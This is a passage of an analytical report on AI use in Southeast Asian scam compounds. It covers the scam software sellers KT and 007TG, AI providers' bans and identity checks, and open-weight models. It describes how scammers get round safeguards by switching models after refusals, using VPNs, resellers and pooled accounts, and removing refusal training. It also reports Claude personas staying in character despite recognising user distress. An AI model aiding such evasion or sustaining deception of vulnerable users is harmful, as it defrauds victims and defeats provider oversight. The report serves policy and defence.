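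Operators may be using AI to reach more victims instead of cutting staff. Amerhauser and Goodwin found little friction between rival scam groups, except over payment channels and money laundering, and suggested that the market is in some ways unlimited. If so, a worker who can handle ten times as many conversations is worth more to the syndicate, which has reason to keep recruiting until it runs short of victims or ways to launder the money. The two workers' accounts are consistent with this, though two men in different scams can't establish a trend. Koorimannil was talking to ten times the minimum number of people required of Okindo, and his compound still forced him to work under guard.

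This evidence suggests that AI has so far increased the number of victims per worker more than it has reduced the number of workers. The forecast that first contact would be automated looks sound, since this is already happening in some places. Fully automating trust-building is now technically plausible and probably affordable, but there is no good public evidence that any compound has done it.

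### Fewer workers, fewer walls

Most of a compound exists to hold its workers. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) reports that the O'Smach complex on Cambodia's border had 10,000 workers and covered about 80 hectares, a figure the Thai military gave on a press tour after occupying the site. If O'Smach had the same staffing pattern as the Myanmar division and chatbots replaced everyone who did first contact and trust-building, about 1,300 people would remain. The division itself would go from 300 people to 39, who could work in a few houses or on one floor of an office building. Some of those 39 manage the other 261 and would also lose their jobs, though a few people would have to supervise the chatbots and appear on video calls.

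A site without captives is also harder to find, because workers who escape, phone their families or contact a charity are among outsiders' main sources of information about compounds. In the earlier invented example, the haven site made $13 million and the regulated one $7 million. If having no captives cut the regulated site's chance of closure from 60% to 20%, it would make 20 × 0.8 − 1 = $15 million. The haven would stay ahead only if its costs fell from $5 million to below $3 million, which might happen because it would also have fewer people to guard.

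Bosses facing arrest warrants would still want to live under someone's protection. But they could live in one country and run their chatbots and remaining staff in several others, so raids on large compounds would matter less. Each small site would still depend on a model, an internet connection and a way to collect money, so the companies that supply those would matter more.

Automation would also remove some of the pressure on governments to act. *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) quotes Ling Li, a researcher on the Gressel study, who expects governments and charities to lose interest if their own citizens are less at risk of trafficking. Recent events support this. Thailand and Cambodia acted after the kidnapping of a Chinese actor and the death of a South Korean man, although the compounds had been defrauding victims abroad for years.

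Li also warned that police would lose informants. Researchers would lose sources too, because most of what the public knows about compounds, including how they use ChatGPT, comes from people who were held in them.

Interpol's Stephanie Baroud doubts that automation would end the trafficking. She told Ang that the criminal networks would use their established routes for other purposes: "It will simply reshape what we are seeing."

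## The software firms that sold AI to scam compounds

Many scam workers paste messages into ChatGPT by hand, but others use software with AI built in. The firms that make this software buy access to models in the ordinary way, add tools for managing chats or staff, and sell the result over Telegram. The AI company's customer is the software developer, so the company may never learn that a scam compound is using its model.

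The most detailed account of this trade is *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), from an investigation by C4ADS with the Associated Press. It starts from interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about the tools they used. C4ADS then downloaded some of those tools, unpacked their code and searched company registers. It examined two product families, KT and 007TG.

### What KT and 007TG did

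KT, short for Kongtian Intelligent Customer Acquisition, sold a program called KT Smart Translation. The program let workers log into their accounts on 14 platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, and chat in more than 100 languages. The translations came from Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Papago, a South Korean service. KT also recorded the conversations, so a supervisor who read only Chinese could check them at any time.

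KT's users could also open four chatbots while they talked to a target. One searched the web, one took bug reports, one was Google's Gemini and one was for role play. A worker could give the role-play chatbot facts about oil engineering, for example, and it would store them and suggest replies that an oil engineer might send. Duncan Okindo, the Kenyan who posed as a Texas rancher, had to paste his targets' questions into ChatGPT one at a time to get similar help.

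Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil used the KT software at Tai Chang to court victims as "Ella", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026). He paid 500,000 rupees ($5,300) for his release after about a month.

007TG, which scammers in the Philippines used, was a catalogue of 13 products. One of the two that C4ADS examined closely, SCRM Champion (probably short for "social customer relationship management"), showed accounts from 15 platforms on one screen, wrote automatic replies, suggested follow-ups and tracked emotional shifts in a target's replies. It was also designed to let users check whether a colleague had already contacted the same person, and to pass targets on. That suits a compound well, since junior workers there hand victims over to senior staff.

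CloudSeven watched the workers. It recorded their hours, took random screenshots of their desktops and produced AI-written reports on their behaviour for their employer.

The rest of the catalogue helped users work at scale without being recognised. ElfProxy supplied internet addresses, Tiger SMS sold phone numbers for registering accounts, and e.PN issued virtual payment cards. iMX System could transfer customer data out of banned WhatsApp accounts. A scam office could therefore buy most of what it needed for the messaging stage in one place.

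Both firms described their products as tools for *chuhai* ("going overseas"), the term for Chinese businesses selling abroad. Much of what they offered would be useful to an honest company. A Shenzhen shop with customers in Brazil needs translation and a way to keep track of its chats, and many lawful employers monitor their staff's screens. Even the tricks for avoiding bans would appeal to spammers who don't commit fraud.

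KT's menus were available in about a dozen languages, including Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, which is spoken in north-east India. The translation feature already covered customers' languages, so the menu languages were for staff. This selection would be odd for most Chinese exporters' sales teams, but it fits a workforce recruited from Myanmar, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

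### How the AI got in

Both firms could use hosted AI models without breaking into anything, since developers get access by opening an account, receiving a key and paying for use through the API. In 2024 someone apparently connected to 007TG advertised on a freelancing site for an engineer to build SCRM Champion. The advertiser asked for translation through services "such as ChatGPT, Google, DeepL, Microsoft, iFlytek, Youdao", and for reverse translation, which probably meant translating each message back into the original language so that somebody could check it.

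SCRM Champion's public documentation shows that its assistant ran on OpenAI's API and on Dify, a service for building applications with LLMs. Dify lets a developer chain requests, switch between models and filter data before it reaches the company that runs the model. The filter could in principle remove details that would reveal a scam, though nobody has shown that 007TG used it for that.

An AI company therefore sees less when its model reaches a compound through such a tool. If the software firm sends all its users' requests through one account, messages from honest shops and scammers arrive mixed together. Checking individual messages doesn't help much either, since the moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested identified none of their romance-baiting conversations as scams. OpenAI did, however, close three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings.

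| Product | AI it could reach | How C4ADS knows | What C4ADS couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | ChatGPT, Gemini, three other translation services and a role-play bot | Trial version, company website and front-end code | Who runs the firm |
| SCRM Champion | OpenAI's models, possibly others through Dify | Public documentation | Which models it used, because its code is encrypted |
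| CloudSeven | More than 20 models and providers | Front-end code | Which models, if any, its monitoring component used |

Front-end code is the part of a program that runs on the user's computer. C4ADS could not access the firms' own servers, which would hold their account keys and records of use. The evidence that KT's role-play bot runs on GPT-4 is weaker than the rest, because C4ADS got it by asking the bot, and chatbots often get their own names and versions wrong.

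### Changing models from a menu

CloudSeven's code could send a request to any of its models and convert the answer into a format the program could use. Users could also choose between versions of the same model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Di Girolamo concludes that scammers who lose access to one platform can easily switch to another.

When a compound can choose from a menu of AI models, a company that bans it while acting alone would lose a customer but barely inconvenience the compound, provided another model does the job about as well. The menu also helps scammers get around refusals, since a scammer whose request one model refuses, as Grok did in Squire's test, can switch to one that complies.

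The choice of models may be narrower than it looks, though. C4ADS names 20 of the models and providers, of which ten are Chinese, nine are American and one, Mistral, is French. A manager who avoided Chinese models, as those in the Gressel study did, would have ten options left, and several of those belong to the same companies. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, and Microsoft is behind both Azure and Phi. Joint action by a few American companies would remove most of the remaining hosted services, but not Llama or Mistral's open-weight models.

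The evidence for easy switching between models also comes mainly from CloudSeven, which monitored workers rather than writing to victims. Its code could call 20 models, but that doesn't show that anybody used them, and the developer may have copied a ready-made connector that included the whole list. SCRM Champion probably had a similar ability through Dify, and KT offered several translation services side by side, so the broader point doesn't depend on CloudSeven alone.

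### A company with an address and one without

A Malaysian national founded 007TG in 2017, and by late 2025 it had branches in eight countries. C4ADS found no company of that name registered in Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates, but it did find HiSeven, a Singapore marketing and technology company with offices in the other three. Internet registration records listed either 007TG's founder or HiSeven as the owner of websites for both, and C4ADS thinks the two were probably the same business.

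HiSeven didn't mention 007TG on its website or social media accounts, but in July 2025 a page on a HiSeven web address advertised the 007TG suite. By October the page required a login and described a property developer. HiSeven seems to have been removing the visible links between the two.

HiSeven also had a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which agreed to provide it with AI services under a memorandum signed in Kuala Lumpur. Di Girolamo dates the memorandum to 2024, although the announcements cited for it are from February 2025. Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. Di Girolamo doesn't claim that Alibaba Cloud knew scammers were using them.

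On paper, HiSeven was a compliant actor. It was a registered company with a named chief executive and partners it could lose. It would probably have passed an AI supplier's identity check, but such a check establishes who the customer is, and the risk here lay with HiSeven's own customers.

KT provided little information about itself that could be verified. Its advertising named a Singapore company that doesn't appear in Singapore's register. C4ADS found six near-copies of its website, with testimonials from users whose photographs came from other people's LinkedIn profiles. The contact numbers were from Hong Kong and worked through WhatsApp. The program's properties page named the wrong developer because whoever built it had left in the default details of a free software tool. That may have been carelessness, but a company selling a program would normally want its own name on it.

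Customers could pay KT through Tron, a cryptocurrency network. According to its critics, Tron carried more than half of all illegal crypto activity in 2024, but it also carries a great deal of ordinary trade, so accepting it proves little on its own.

### What the buyers took in

Tron and similar blockchains publicly record which wallet paid which, but not who controls each wallet. Analysts have to work that out from other evidence, such as victims' reports or addresses that a seller has advertised. If a wallet known to belong to a scam network pays a software seller, the network is probably a customer.

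At the Associated Press's request, the crypto-tracing firm TRM Labs followed the money of scammers who had bought the two sets of tools and found that they had taken in tens of millions of dollars. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), which summarises the news agency's findings, reports that payments between April 2024 and December 2025 connected 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million.

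The $75 million is the networks' income, not 007TG's, and nobody has shown how much of it came from using the software. A network might have bought phone numbers from the catalogue and never used the AI. The sum is small for this industry. At USIP's rate of $350 a day per scammer, about 335 scammers would take in $75 million over those 21 months, and that is roughly the staff of the one Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. The tracing probably found only some of the customers' wallets, though it is possible that 007TG had few big customers.

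The payments strengthen the case that criminals used these tools. The only earlier evidence of use was interviews with scammers, who might misremember a product's name. The payments don't show what the sellers knew about their buyers.

### December 2025

007TG announced in December 2025 that it was closing. It said hackers had compromised its servers and that it couldn't restore them. HiSeven wound down its websites the same month, and both firms deleted their Telegram channels.

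The hacking story could be true. Chinese authorities had seized the website of a similar product, Haiwang SCRM, late in 2025 and published records from the case. According to Di Girolamo, the people behind Haiwang had been in contact with 007TG's Telegram bots, had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the platform offline. They look like rivals who were already attacking 007TG, though their access could also mean they were partners who fell out.

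The owners may instead have closed the business because they expected police action. Trading on Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace that served scammers, effectively stopped at about the same time, although C4ADS could not confirm a direct link between the two events. HiSeven had also begun to hide its connection with 007TG by October, which a hack in December does not easily explain. The owners might have welcomed a technical excuse to close, but there is no public evidence of an arrest or a charge against HiSeven.

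After the closure, C4ADS found pages advertising 007TG and SCRM Champion on the website of a third company, Fengxiang Chuhai. The pages sent visitors to Haiwang's address, which by then displayed the Chinese authorities' report on the case. This does not establish a direct link between 007TG and Haiwang. Fengxiang Chuhai's website had almost the same layout as 007TG's, and the company may have been an affiliate or a copycat trying to take 007TG's customers.

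Competitors wanted 007TG's customers. On 12 December the software company RoxyBrowser published an article about the hack in which it asked how people in the overseas trade could choose a more secure alternative. Nobody has measured whether scams fell when 007TG disappeared, or how many of its buyers switched to other suppliers.

In August 2026 Eric Huber, who works on criminal threats at TD Bank, demonstrated software used by scam compounds at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. One app, Editone, lets a worker load a victim's profile and a made-up persona, then suggests replies that fit both. It can also clone voices. Another app tracks each victim through the stages of the fraud and sets workers a daily quota of contacts, with punishment for those who fall short (Witts, 2026, *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*).

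Huber stressed that these tools don't automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming", which matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025. The presentation shows that specialist groups were still selling reply generators and victim-tracking systems eight months after one of the best-known suppliers closed. It doesn't show whether any of 007TG's former customers use the newer apps.

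### When the seller is liable

A scammer who uses KT commits fraud, but it is much less clear whether KT's makers also commit a crime. Prosecutors in the United States and Britain pursue AI-enabled fraud under general fraud and cybercrime laws, which Di Girolamo points out focus on the criminal act and not on the tool. The EU's ban on manipulative AI systems doesn't mention software like this, though a tool with a model built into it might count as such a system.

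The US Supreme Court considered when a supplier becomes part of a buyer's conspiracy in two cases from the 1940s. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), it held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers didn't join the distillers' conspiracy just by supplying the goods, even if they knew they would be used to make illegal spirits. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could need. The wholesaler had encouraged large orders and had been warned that such doctors were using it as a source. Because morphine was a restricted drug, the Court thought the quantities and sales methods were much stronger evidence of intent than they would be for sugar.

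Translation software has lawful uses, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the seller meant to help the fraud. The public record on 007TG and KT contains only hints of that intent. The sellers hid who owned them, sold through Telegram and offered features for avoiding bans. Each of these has an innocent explanation, or at least one that falls short of fraud. C4ADS states in its report's summary that the marketing operations "target criminals", but on its web page (C4ADS, 2026) it states that they "likely" do. The sellers' Telegram conversations with customers would be better evidence of intent than the code, but the 007TG channels are gone.

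Sellers are easier to take to court when their products have no honest use. Huber's victim-tracking system seems to be one such product, since a lawful business has no need to record the stages of a fraud. Phishing kits, which let buyers set up fake websites that steal card details, are another. On 12 June 2026 Google sued a Chinese network over 131 such kits, alleging that it had used Gemini to target hundreds of thousands of Americans, according to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network*. In what appears to be the same case, investigators seized the sellers' servers, online store and thousands of web addresses. Ynet's *FBI: Chinese hackers behind massive AI-powered phishing network* reports estimated losses of $1.9 billion since July 2023. The seized wallets held about $100,000. Most of the money stolen with a scam kit probably goes to its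 buyers, so taking down a seller can interrupt the business without recovering much for victims.

Di Girolamo suggests that police draw up formal criteria for judging whether a software vendor is knowingly supporting scams. Investigators could also require a record of which APIs and cloud services a suspect program uses. Both would help police choose which vendors to investigate, but neither would change what a prosecutor has to prove.

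China's Ministry of Public Security has proposed a Network Crime Prevention and Control Law aimed at companies that supply the cybercrime economy. It was still a proposal in February 2026, when C4ADS published its findings. China's proposal at the UN would cover suppliers that should have known about the crime, even if they did not. If the domestic law does the same, Chinese prosecutors would have less to prove than those in the United States.

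The Haiwang case shows that China didn't need the new law to act against scam software. The authorities said the criminal group behind the platform had probably broken existing laws on hacking, damage to computer systems and fraud. Acting against a Singapore company would be harder, but 007TG depended partly on people in China. Job advertisements on a Chinese recruitment site indicate that a marketing company in Guangzhou provided it with operational services, and a supplier law could apply to that company even if HiSeven had no presence in China. For KT, investigators would first have to identify the seller.

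## Account bans and identity checks at AI companies

When an AI company closes a scam crew's accounts, the crew can open new ones or get access through a reseller, so the effect of a ban depends on how quickly the company notices the crew and how hard it is to get back in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse they have stopped. The reports describe scammers' methods in detail but contain very little about how many scammers the companies missed.

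### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model has every message a user sends and every reply the model gives, along with the account's email address, payment details, times of use and internet address. A VPN disguises the internet address, but the other records can still reveal who or where the user is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case unrelated to scams in which users behind VPNs wrote emails as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy. They typed in the simplified characters of mainland China, which Hong Kong mostly doesn't use, and kept mainland office hours. Some scammers are less careful. One user in Cambodia gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

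The provider can close an account, look for others that share its payment details or connections, and pass what it finds to other companies and the police. It sees much less when people use its AI through a software firm, because the account then belongs to the firm. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so investigators can't review them later.

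### The networks OpenAI found

OpenAI has published scam cases since February 2025. At least nine of them are, in OpenAI's judgment, likely from Cambodia and Myanmar.

| Published | Location | Known lead | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Cambodia | Meta found related activity | Translating romance-baiting chats, commenting on strangers' posts |
| February 2025 | Cambodia | None known | Translating between Urdu and English for a fake-review job scam |
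| June 2025 | Cambodia | Text to an OpenAI investigator | Translating messages for a fake-job scam |
| October 2025 | Cambodia | Text to an OpenAI investigator | Writing texts and faking a group chat among investors |
| October 2025 | Cambodia | None known | Inventing investment experts and writing as them |
| October 2025 | Myanmar | None known | Scam content and running the office |
| February 2026 | Cambodia | None known | Partly automated romance scam against Indonesians |
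| February 2026 | Cambodia | None known | Posing as lawyers who recover stolen money |
| July 2026 | Cambodia (Poipet) | Tip from WhatsApp | Fake personas, translation, forged documents, job advertisements |

OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it closed in any of these cases. It refers to "a cluster" or "a network", and in the Indonesian case to a cluster and one API customer. Anthropic, by contrast, reported 16 accounts for two Iranian surveillance units and analysed 832 accounts that it had banned in a year for malicious cyber activity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

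The leads OpenAI has published came from outside its own monitoring. *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes scammers who texted what seemed to be random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The same thing happened with an American number. Two such coincidences suggest that the networks sent enormous numbers of texts, and that OpenAI's software might not have found the networks alone, though the company doesn't say whether it was already watching them. The published cases aren't a representative sample, because an account that a filter closes on its first day is unlikely to become a case study.

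### Mostly translation

Scammers mostly used ChatGPT for relatively simple tasks such as translation, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). The Wrong Number network typically translated a victim's message into Chinese, then translated the Chinese reply back into English, Spanish, Swahili or another language. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) translated between Urdu and English. The Myanmar centre also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places and manage its accounts. Some of its users asked ChatGPT what penalties people face if police catch them running online scams.

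Scammers in a more ambitious Cambodian operation had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for fake investment experts and employees of nonexistent trading firms. They then asked for social media posts in those characters' voices, and often pasted in a target's message and told the model to continue the conversation.

The Indonesian scam went further and automated part of the work. Paid advertisements for a dating service called "Klub Romantis" targeted men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where they received messages from both human scammers and automated systems. A "mentor" using ChatGPT then pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also had ChatGPT produce daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take in one last payment.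 OpenAI thinks the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed.

A crew that only needs translation can switch to many other tools, including the ordinary translation services that KT offered alongside ChatGPT. A ban would hurt the Indonesian scam more, because its receptionist ran on the API and would immediately stop answering everyone. OpenAI's reports therefore probably give a better picture of scammers who depend heavily on its models than of those who can easily replace them.

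### A dating service that ran on Claude

Anthropic's closest case, described in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is much larger. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with personas that ran on Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 messages per person. If all 25,000 conversations ran at once, they would occupy 250 workers at the pace of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who handled about 100 people a shift at Tai Chang.

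The apps also used gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. The workers' chat was partly automated, since a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

The studio made its money by selling the in-app coins that users needed to keep matching and chatting, and Anthropic doesn't describe any fake investments. The studio wasn't a scam compound, so the finding that no compound is known to have fully automated its trust-building still stands. But the case removes most of the doubt that a hosted model can keep up affectionate conversations with thousands of strangers who believe they are talking to a person.

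An earlier case involved a smaller tool. Anthropic (2025) reported on a romance scam bot, which its operator offered to other scammers over Telegram.

Google has published less on this kind of fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers hacking and propaganda but has no romance or investment scam case. Google says it disables malicious accounts on Gemini. The software that the Associated Press and C4ADS examined included Google's models, so the absence of a case doesn't mean scammers avoid them.

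OpenAI closed three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings about that software. OpenAI said the account holders had used its models to support online scams, which could describe either a software seller or individual scammers. If one account belonged to a seller that sent all its customers' requests through it, closing it could have cut off several compounds, but closing three individual scammers' accounts would have had little effect on the industry. OpenAI acted on evidence that journalists had gathered by interviewing scammers and analyzing their software.

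### Harmless messages, revealing patterns

Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the dating apps' deception or money-making. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. In a few sampled conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character. The three moderation tools Gressel and colleagues tested also had difficulty detecting deception in affectionate messages.

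Translation is even harder to judge, since a request for "I miss you" in Japanese could come from a scammer or from anyone in a long-distance relationship. The companies therefore look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. In the Wrong Number case, the same supposed employers appeared in numerous ChatGPT conversations, and other people had already identified two of them as task scams. In Poipet, some users wrote to victims while others recorded staff debts and fines. Each of these activities could have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to find one for a company that translates love letters, forges passports and fines its staff.

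Scammers who keep their office work off ChatGPT would be harder to spot. Anthropic found that weapons developers divided their work into many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A compound divides its work in a similar way without trying to hide it, because each worker handles only a small share of the conversations.

Providers need more than a good filter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in 10,000 accounts used for translation belongs to a scammer, and that a filter catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 scammers and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flags would be right. If a tip narrowed the search to a group where half the accounts belonged to scammers, about 99 in 100 flags from the same filter would be right.

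This is why WhatsApp's lead and the investigators' text messages were valuable. AI companies also share information with others. OpenAI passed signals from Poipet to industry partners and the authorities, and Anthropic told other AI companies about their models' roles in the dating apps. The drawback of searching for patterns is that providers have to keep and sometimes read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic now argues that spotting misuse of its models for biology requires at least some data retention.

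### What happens after a ban

None of the three companies has published how often banned scammers return, how long it typically takes to detect scammers, or what share of scam use it catches. The best evidence comes from scattered remarks and from cases that aren't about scams.

OpenAI says scammers, especially large scam centres, very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some changes. Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its output, apparently because they thought the dashes would show that it was machine-written. When WhatsApp banned one Cambodian network's groups, the network's operators wrote messages blaming the bans on a competitor's false reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, returned.

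Anthropic gives the clearest timeline of a banned operator's return. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Like a scam boss, the operator had paying customers to keep, but probably had more technical skill than most scam crews.

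OpenAI says it investigated and disrupted the Wrong Number network "swiftly" but does not say how many days it took. It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI acted against the fake-lawyer scam. The FBI issued a public warning about that scam in August 2025. OpenAI described its bans in February 2026 but did not say when it had made them, and they may well have come before the FBI's warning.

The closest thing to a figure for the share of scam use caught is an estimate OpenAI made in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers used ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the estimate, which can't include scam messages that nobody recognised. It also hasn't said how much of the scam use it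 counted led to a ban.

Without those figures, the cost of bans to a scam crew is a matter of arithmetic and guesswork. Let p be the price of a replacement account, t the value of the working time lost in changing over, and D the number of days an account lasts. Bans then cost each worker's boss

(p + t) ÷ D per day

Suppose a new account costs $20 and replacing a banned one takes one hour of a 16-hour shift. At USIP's figure of $350 a day brought in per worker, that hour is worth about $22. If accounts last ten days, bans cost $4.20 a day, or 1.2% of what the worker brings in. If they last one day, bans cost $42, or 12%. A crew that uses the free version of ChatGPT, as Duncan Okindo did at KK Park, would lose only the time. At these prices, bans are a minor expense unless they come very quickly.

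Refusals and bans can also fail because users can continue the work elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for state intelligence. Anthropic's ban stopped the design work, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not shut it down.

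When a provider closes an account, it also loses its view of what happens inside a compound, such as the apparent escape attempts in the Poipet conversations. The Record reported that the Poipet network aimed its fake job advertisements at people in India. OpenAI says it couldn't determine any individual's circumstances. It shared information with the relevant authorities, but it is unknown whether that helped anyone get out.

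### Country lists

AI companies also decide where to offer their services. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports API access and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the API, or offer it to others, anywhere else. Cambodia is on the list, so a developer in Poipet can sign up without hiding their location, and OpenAI can't close the account based on location alone.

People in places a provider doesn't serve can use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else. Nearly all the insiders Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said workers reached ChatGPT this way. The China-based dating studio got around Anthropic's regional restrictions through resellers, and a Russian team building software for attack drones did so by routing its traffic through rented servers.

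A VPN doesn't hide what a user types from the AI provider. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that OpenAI found and banned Russian users who had used VPNs while promoting a think tank tied to an influence operation. The main use of a provider's list of supported regions may be to give it a simple reason to close an account. Anthropic's biology filter let through nearly all the work of two researchers who were redesigning toxins, but the company banned them because they were in unsupported regions, so it didn't have to prove that they meant harm.

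OpenAI could ban accounts in Cambodia because of their location if it removed the country from its list of supported countries. Honest users among Cambodia's roughly 17 million people would then lose access or have to break the rules to keep it, while the scam compounds could get around the ban with the VPNs they already have. Scam centres operate in at least 27 countries, so a provider that excluded all of those countries would have far fewer customers.

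### Checking who the customer is

An identity check would make every ban more effective by making replacement accounts more expensive. Suppose a new account needs a verified identity that costs the crew $500. If accounts last ten days, bans would cost about $52 a day, or 15% of the worker's takings, up from 1.2%.

Microsoft proposed in 2023 that companies offering powerful models should know who their customers are, an idea borrowed from banking. In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. A representative had to show a government-issued identity document from a country on OpenAI's list, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic has called for trusted-user programmes in biology and wants evidence about an account and its institution before it offers its most capable help. Governments have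 considered similar checks on customers who rent computing power.

These rules restrict access to the most capable models, which scammers mostly don't need. An early-2025 model held the attention of Gressel's volunteers for a week, and translation takes less capability than that. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, filters on the stronger models blocked a researcher's work on bird flu, so the researcher used the weakest ones. That hampered the pathogen research, but it would make little difference to a scammer. Checks on API customers also miss workers who paste messages into an ordinary chatbot account, as in most of the use that insiders described.

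Extending the checks to every chatbot user would reach those workers but seriously harm everyone else. Providers or their contractors would hold copies of users' identity documents alongside conversations about their health, marriages and politics. A breach would expose all of this, and a government could demand it. Dissidents would have good reason to stay away, and people without documents would be shut out. Compounds routinely confiscate workers' passports, so a boss could have many genuine ones. A survivor who escaped without papers might fail a check that the boss could pass with the survivor's passport.

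Resold access causes a different problem, because the identity check covers only the first customer, as it would have with HiSeven. Anthropic traced one grant application about poxviruses to an account that was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Google describes services that pool many accounts behind a single connection, which can hide individual users' patterns from a provider's monitoring. Some resellers also use stolen credentials, so the identity the provider verified belongs to the victim of the theft.

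If 50 workers share the $500 account through a reseller, each replacement costs $10 per worker, less than the $20 account in the first example. The reseller can also keep spare accounts ready so that its customers lose no time when one is banned.

Google suggests that AI providers analyse network data to identify services that pool accounts. Anthropic says it worked with partners in May 2026 to take down the relay networks that the virologists' platform used. Providers could also require software firms to check their own customers and keep records that investigators can inspect. Honest firms would bear the cost, while a firm like KT, which hid its own identity, would have little reason to do the checks properly.

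## Open-weight models and the limits of chip controls

An AI company can ban a scam crew only from models it runs itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines. The developer can't read their conversations or cut off their access.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes other safeguards that developers give up when they release a model's weights. Monitoring, message filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, and nobody can recall the copies.

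A scam crew doesn't need its own computers to use an open-weight model, because many companies run these models for paying customers. These hosts can read messages and close accounts, as OpenAI does. But if one closes the crew's account, the crew can buy access to the same model from another host, and its scripts and instructions will work as before.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

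Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by about three months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores each major open-weight model on an index built for comparing models over time, then finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

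AI companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, but that matters little for scams because scammers can't use those models.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag.

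Barry estimates the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). The method resembles Raschka's, with an index made up only of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch counted the months up to October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag at release was four or five months.

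By comparing release dates, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, one of the models in that study, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held. Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

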